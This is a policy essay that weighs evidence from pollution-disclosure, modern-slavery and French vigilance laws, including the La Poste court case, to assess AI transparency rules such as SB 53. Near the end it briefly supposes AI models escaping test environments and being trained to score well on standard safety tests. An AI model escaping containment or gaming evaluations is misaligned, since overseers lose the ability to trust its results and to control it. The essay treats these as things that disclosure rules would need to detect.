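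Releases of chemicals listed in the Toxics Release Inventory fell by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995, according to Fung and O'Rourke in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*. They attribute the decline to "populist maximin regulation", in which the public puts the most pressure on the worst performers. If they are right, the inventory's record is encouraging for AI transparency laws, because the least careful developer may create most of the risk.

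However, the 45 per cent figure compares the same chemicals before and after, with no comparison group, and other rules were also reducing pollution. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, note that chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of TRI releases by weight. They cite two earlier studies that found strong evidence that the inventory worked and two that found little or none. One of the latter two found no change in total releases, only in the balance between on-site and off-site releases.

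A related programme, 33/50, looked even more successful. The Environmental Protection Agency invited more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies exceeded the targets by 1994, but the Clean Air Act also covered all 17 chemicals, and researchers disagree about whether the voluntary programme had any separate effect. Bui and Kapon found that the TRI database marked only two of the 17 as covered by the act, so even researchers who tried to separate the programme's effect from the act's may have failed.

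A later programme for greenhouse gases allowed a better comparison. Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions, which the government publishes. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, by Yang, Muller and Liang, found that power plants subject to the rule cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent relative to other plants. A plant can do this and still emit more in total if it generates more electricity. A company with plants on both sides of the threshold could also shift production to the ones that don't report.

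### Pollution plans that factories wrote themselves

The toxic-chemical planning laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s are the closest parallel to self-written AI frameworks among policies whose effects have been measured. Each plant had to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states prescribed neither the methods nor the results, so these laws fit the management-based type that Coglianese and Lazer described.

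In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in the 14 states that required plans with those elsewhere. Plants that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases more, and they were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution rather than treat it afterwards.

This is good evidence that a plan can change behaviour even when the company chooses its goals. But states didn't adopt these laws at random. Comparing changes over time accounts for permanent differences between states, such as a larger chemical industry, but not for every difference in how states were changing. A state whose voters were becoming more concerned about pollution might have both passed a planning law and sent out more inspectors.

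Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that a broad group of state pollution-prevention programmes reduced a plant's average annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. The programmes included technical advice, training, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of mandatory plans. The sample also included only plants that had to report in all 16 years, which leaves out those that opened or closed during the period.

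They also found that technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that fixed rules didn't already cover, which supports using softer measures in areas of AI where no standard exists. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. The tests an AI developer promises to run internally are more like the chemicals that regulators couldn't easily monitor.

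An average reduction can also include plants that did nothing. If 100 plants of equal size reduce their releases by 13 per cent on average, each might have achieved 13 per cent, or 90 might have achieved 14.4 per cent while the other ten ignored their plans. The second outcome may be acceptable for pollution, where total releases matter most, but it is much less reassuring for a catastrophic risk that comes mainly from one careless company.

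The factories also had a financial reason to find improvements. Preventing pollution includes using raw materials more efficiently, for example by losing less solvent to evaporation, so a compulsory review could reveal savings that managers had overlooked. An AI developer may save money by finding a fault before release, but it is more likely to discover that it needs an expensive safeguard or a delay. Plants may also make the cheapest improvements first, so an early fall in pollution doesn't show that later plans will achieve as much.

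### Can anyone trust the reported figures?

These studies of toxic chemicals rely on figures that the plants reported. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a chemical but reports only 70. After a new planning law, it measures its releases more accurately, reduces them to 90 tonnes and reports 85. Its reported releases have risen by 21 per cent, although its actual releases have fallen by 10 per cent.

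Reported figures can also show a cut that did not happen. If the plant still releases 100 tonnes but lowers its report from 70 to 60, it appears to have cut pollution by 14 per cent, about the size of the effect that Bui and Kapon found. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kinds of programme, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

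Constant under-reporting wouldn't distort a comparison of percentage changes. The results would be wrong only if the new laws changed how plants reported, which is possible because a planning law makes managers pay more attention to the figures. The mine study has less of this problem because it also uses inspectors' citations.

AI companies also measure their own models, and a weaker test can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose two companies release equally capable models. One gives testers two weeks and finds that its model helps novices complete 60 per cent of a dangerous procedure, while the other gives testers one day and reports 25 per cent. Readers who compared only the published results would favour the company that tested less thoroughly.

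### British statements and French plans

Britain and France both have laws about abuses in companies' supply chains. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires a statement, while France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires a plan that a court can judge.

| | Section 54 of the UK act | French law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Organisations doing business in the UK with turnover of at least £36 million | Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries |
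| What they must publish | A yearly statement of the steps they took against slavery, or that they took none | A plan that covers serious harm to people and the environment, and a report on how they carried it out |
| Standard for the measures | None | "Reasonable" vigilance and "adapted" measures |
| Who can go to court | The government | Anyone with a sufficient legal interest, after giving the company notice and three months to comply |
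| What a court can order | Publication of a statement | A better plan, with a daily penalty if necessary, and compensation for harm |

The British duty is very light, but many companies still haven't met it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* assessed more than 16,000 statements over five years and found that 40 per cent of companies persistently failed to comply. The centre campaigns on these issues, but a study for the Financial Reporting Council also found shortcomings. *Modern slavery reporting practices in the UK* (2022) examined 100 listed companies and concluded that reporting lacked the information that shareholders and others needed. One in ten of these companies published no statement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The CFO's *Modern slavery “still not a mainstream concern” for UK companies, watchdog says* reports that 40 per cent gave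 enough detail about risks in their supply chains and 28 per cent disclosed an action plan.

The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but *ESG Quick Guide*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, reports no known case in which it has done so. A company that ignored the act therefore faced little risk of government enforcement.

These figures measure how well companies reported, not how much slavery remained in their supply chains. They have no comparison group, so they don't prove that the act had no effect. The British act is also weaker than SB 53, which specifies topics companies must cover and carries fines.

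Even full reporting would be hard to interpret. IEMA's *Just one in four global companies disclose finding modern slavery* (2025) reports on a benchmark of the 100 largest listed companies that do business in Britain, of which only 23 disclosed finding a case of modern slavery. The other 77 might have had cleaner supply chains, or they might not have looked properly. A low number of discovered abuses is therefore a less reliable sign of good conduct than a low number of injuries at a mine. An AI developer that reports no dangerous capabilities might likewise have none, or it might not have tested for them properly.

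Britain is considering a stricter version of the act. A government bill would make companies report on prescribed topics and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It would make statements fuller and more reliable, but it wouldn't require companies to investigate their supply chains.

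### How French courts judged La Poste's plan

The French law lists five things a plan must contain: a map of the company's risks, regular evaluation of subsidiaries and suppliers, suitable measures against serious harm, a system for receiving warnings, and a way to monitor whether the measures work. It doesn't specify how detailed any of these must be. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe how they "approach" ten topics without specifying how much detail to give.

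The trade union SUD PTT complained in 2020 that La Poste, France's postal group, had an inadequate plan, and sued in 2021. La Poste argued that a broad description of risks covered every form they could take, and that a detailed description could reveal confidential information. AI developers could make the same arguments about their frameworks.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris largely sided with the union in *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023). It ordered La Poste to write a proper risk map, evaluate subcontractors against it, develop its warning system with the unions, and publish a real monitoring system. The Cour d'appel de Paris confirmed all four orders on appeal in *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025).

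The judges compared the parts of the plan with one another and with the evidence in the case. La Poste checked its subcontractors' drivers for licences and alcohol, for instance, but its risk map didn't mention road safety. The map also omitted illegal employment, although the evidence showed it was a serious risk. La Poste called several risks "under control" without saying how severe they were. The appeal court held that a map must identify the most serious risks separately from the measures against them. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer that reports a model is safe "with our safeguards" to also disclose what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

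La Poste's monitoring failed for a different reason. It published figures on sick leave, energy use and the proportion of women in management, but they didn't show whether its measures prevented the harms in its plan. An AI company could similarly report how many tests it ran and how many employees it trained without showing that its safeguards work.

The lower court also held that the measures themselves had to be precise enough to work and couldn't be general declarations of intent. A promise to apply "the mitigations that senior staff consider warranted" would probably fail that test. But the court refused to order the specific measures that the union wanted, because it thought the law let judges demand a better plan but not write it for the company. One dispute was whether La Poste should automatically end its contract with any subcontractor that employed people illegally. The court treated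 this as a strategic choice for the company to work out with unions and others, and noted that some undocumented workers had stayed on at one site after their first employer lost its contract.

The appeal court didn't rule on the mitigation measures because neither side had appealed that part of the judgment. The lower court's view that vague measures are unlawful therefore has less authority than the ruling on the risk map, but it still helps critics of weak plans.

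The case had some practical effect. After the appeal, La Poste (2025) said it had already carried out part of the first judgment, though it claimed that the appeal court had substantially corrected the lower court's reading of the law. La Poste's *Plan de vigilance 2025* (2026) includes indicators tied to its priority risks, which addresses one of the faults the judges found. But La Poste had been improving its plans every year before the ruling, which is why the lower court rejected the union's request for a penalty of €50,000 a day. Improvements in the plan also don't prove that working conditions improved.

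Nearly five years passed between the union's first formal complaint and the appeal ruling. The first judgment took effect while the appeal was pending, but it came more than three years after the complaint. Such a delay would be a bigger problem for AI, because frontier developers would have replaced their models several times by then.

Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen describe a ruling of 12 March 2026 against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher as the first to make a French parent company pay compensation for harm caused by shortcomings in its plan. A French company can be liable for putting too little in its plan, whereas SB 53's penalty for broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

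The scope of the French law is still in dispute. On 25 June 2026 the Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to revise the climate-risk section of its plan, according to Mongabay's *French court orders TotalEnergies to disclose climate impacts in vigilance plan* (2026). The order covered emissions from customers' use of the company's products. La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports that TotalEnergies decided to appeal, arguing that the law doesn't cover what consumers do with its products.

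### When disclosure changes behaviour

Disclosure had its clearest effect in mining, where readers could compare the numbers, investors could punish a bad record, and accidents happened often enough to count. The table shows how far the other cases meet these conditions.

| Case | Comparable numbers | An audience able to punish | Frequent, observable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Injuries and citations | Investors, as well as inspectors | Yes |
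| Toxic chemicals | Pounds of each chemical | Local residents, campaigners, investors and regulators | Yes, but plants report their own figures |
| UK slavery statements | Very few | Investors and customers, but officials did little | Abuses are often hidden |
| AI frameworks | Few, because companies choose their own tests and thresholds | Some customers, employees and investors, and the state if a company breaks a promise | Not for catastrophes |

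Regulators could make AI test results easier to compare by requiring every developer to run the same tests under the same conditions. This would make it harder for a company to look safe by giving its testers too little time, though companies might train their models to do well on those tests. The tests would also need an outside examiner, for the same reason that inspectors' citations are more trustworthy than a mine's own reports.

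The audience for AI disclosures may grow as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. A rule like Dodd-Frank's could require listed developers to report every serious loss of control in their SEC filings. Investors might react strongly to incidents they expected to bring lawsuits or drive away customers, but less strongly to a small risk of enormous harm to outsiders. People near a chemical plant can press it to change because they know they are exposed, but the future victims of an AI catastrophe don't know who they are.

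Infrequent outcomes are the hardest problem to solve. Suppose a group of mines would normally have 1,000 independent injuries in a year. A 13 per cent reduction would mean 130 fewer injuries, about four times the typical chance variation, so researchers could detect it within a year.

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a law would halve that risk if it worked. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 37 per cent if the law didn't work and 61 per cent if it did. Someone who started out thinking the law was as likely to work as not would be only about 62 per cent confident that it had worked after ten years without a catastrophe. A weak law and an effective one could easily have the same safety record until a catastrophe happened.

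Near misses, such as escapes from test environments, could provide evidence sooner if SB 53 required companies to report more of them. Companies would also need to report how many tests they ran. If one company had 60 escapes in 100,000 tests and another had 10 in 5,000, the first would look worse if both published only their total escapes, even though its rate was lower (0.6 per thousand tests, compared with 2). The rates could still be misleading if the tests differed in difficulty.

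A French-style review of a plan avoids part of this problem, because a court can order improvements before serious harm occurs. But the judges in the La Poste case could use strikes, a labour inspector's letter and other evidence to see which risks the company had left out. A judge reviewing an AI framework would have less such evidence and would have to rely heavily on competitors' frameworks, expert witnesses and incidents that had become public.
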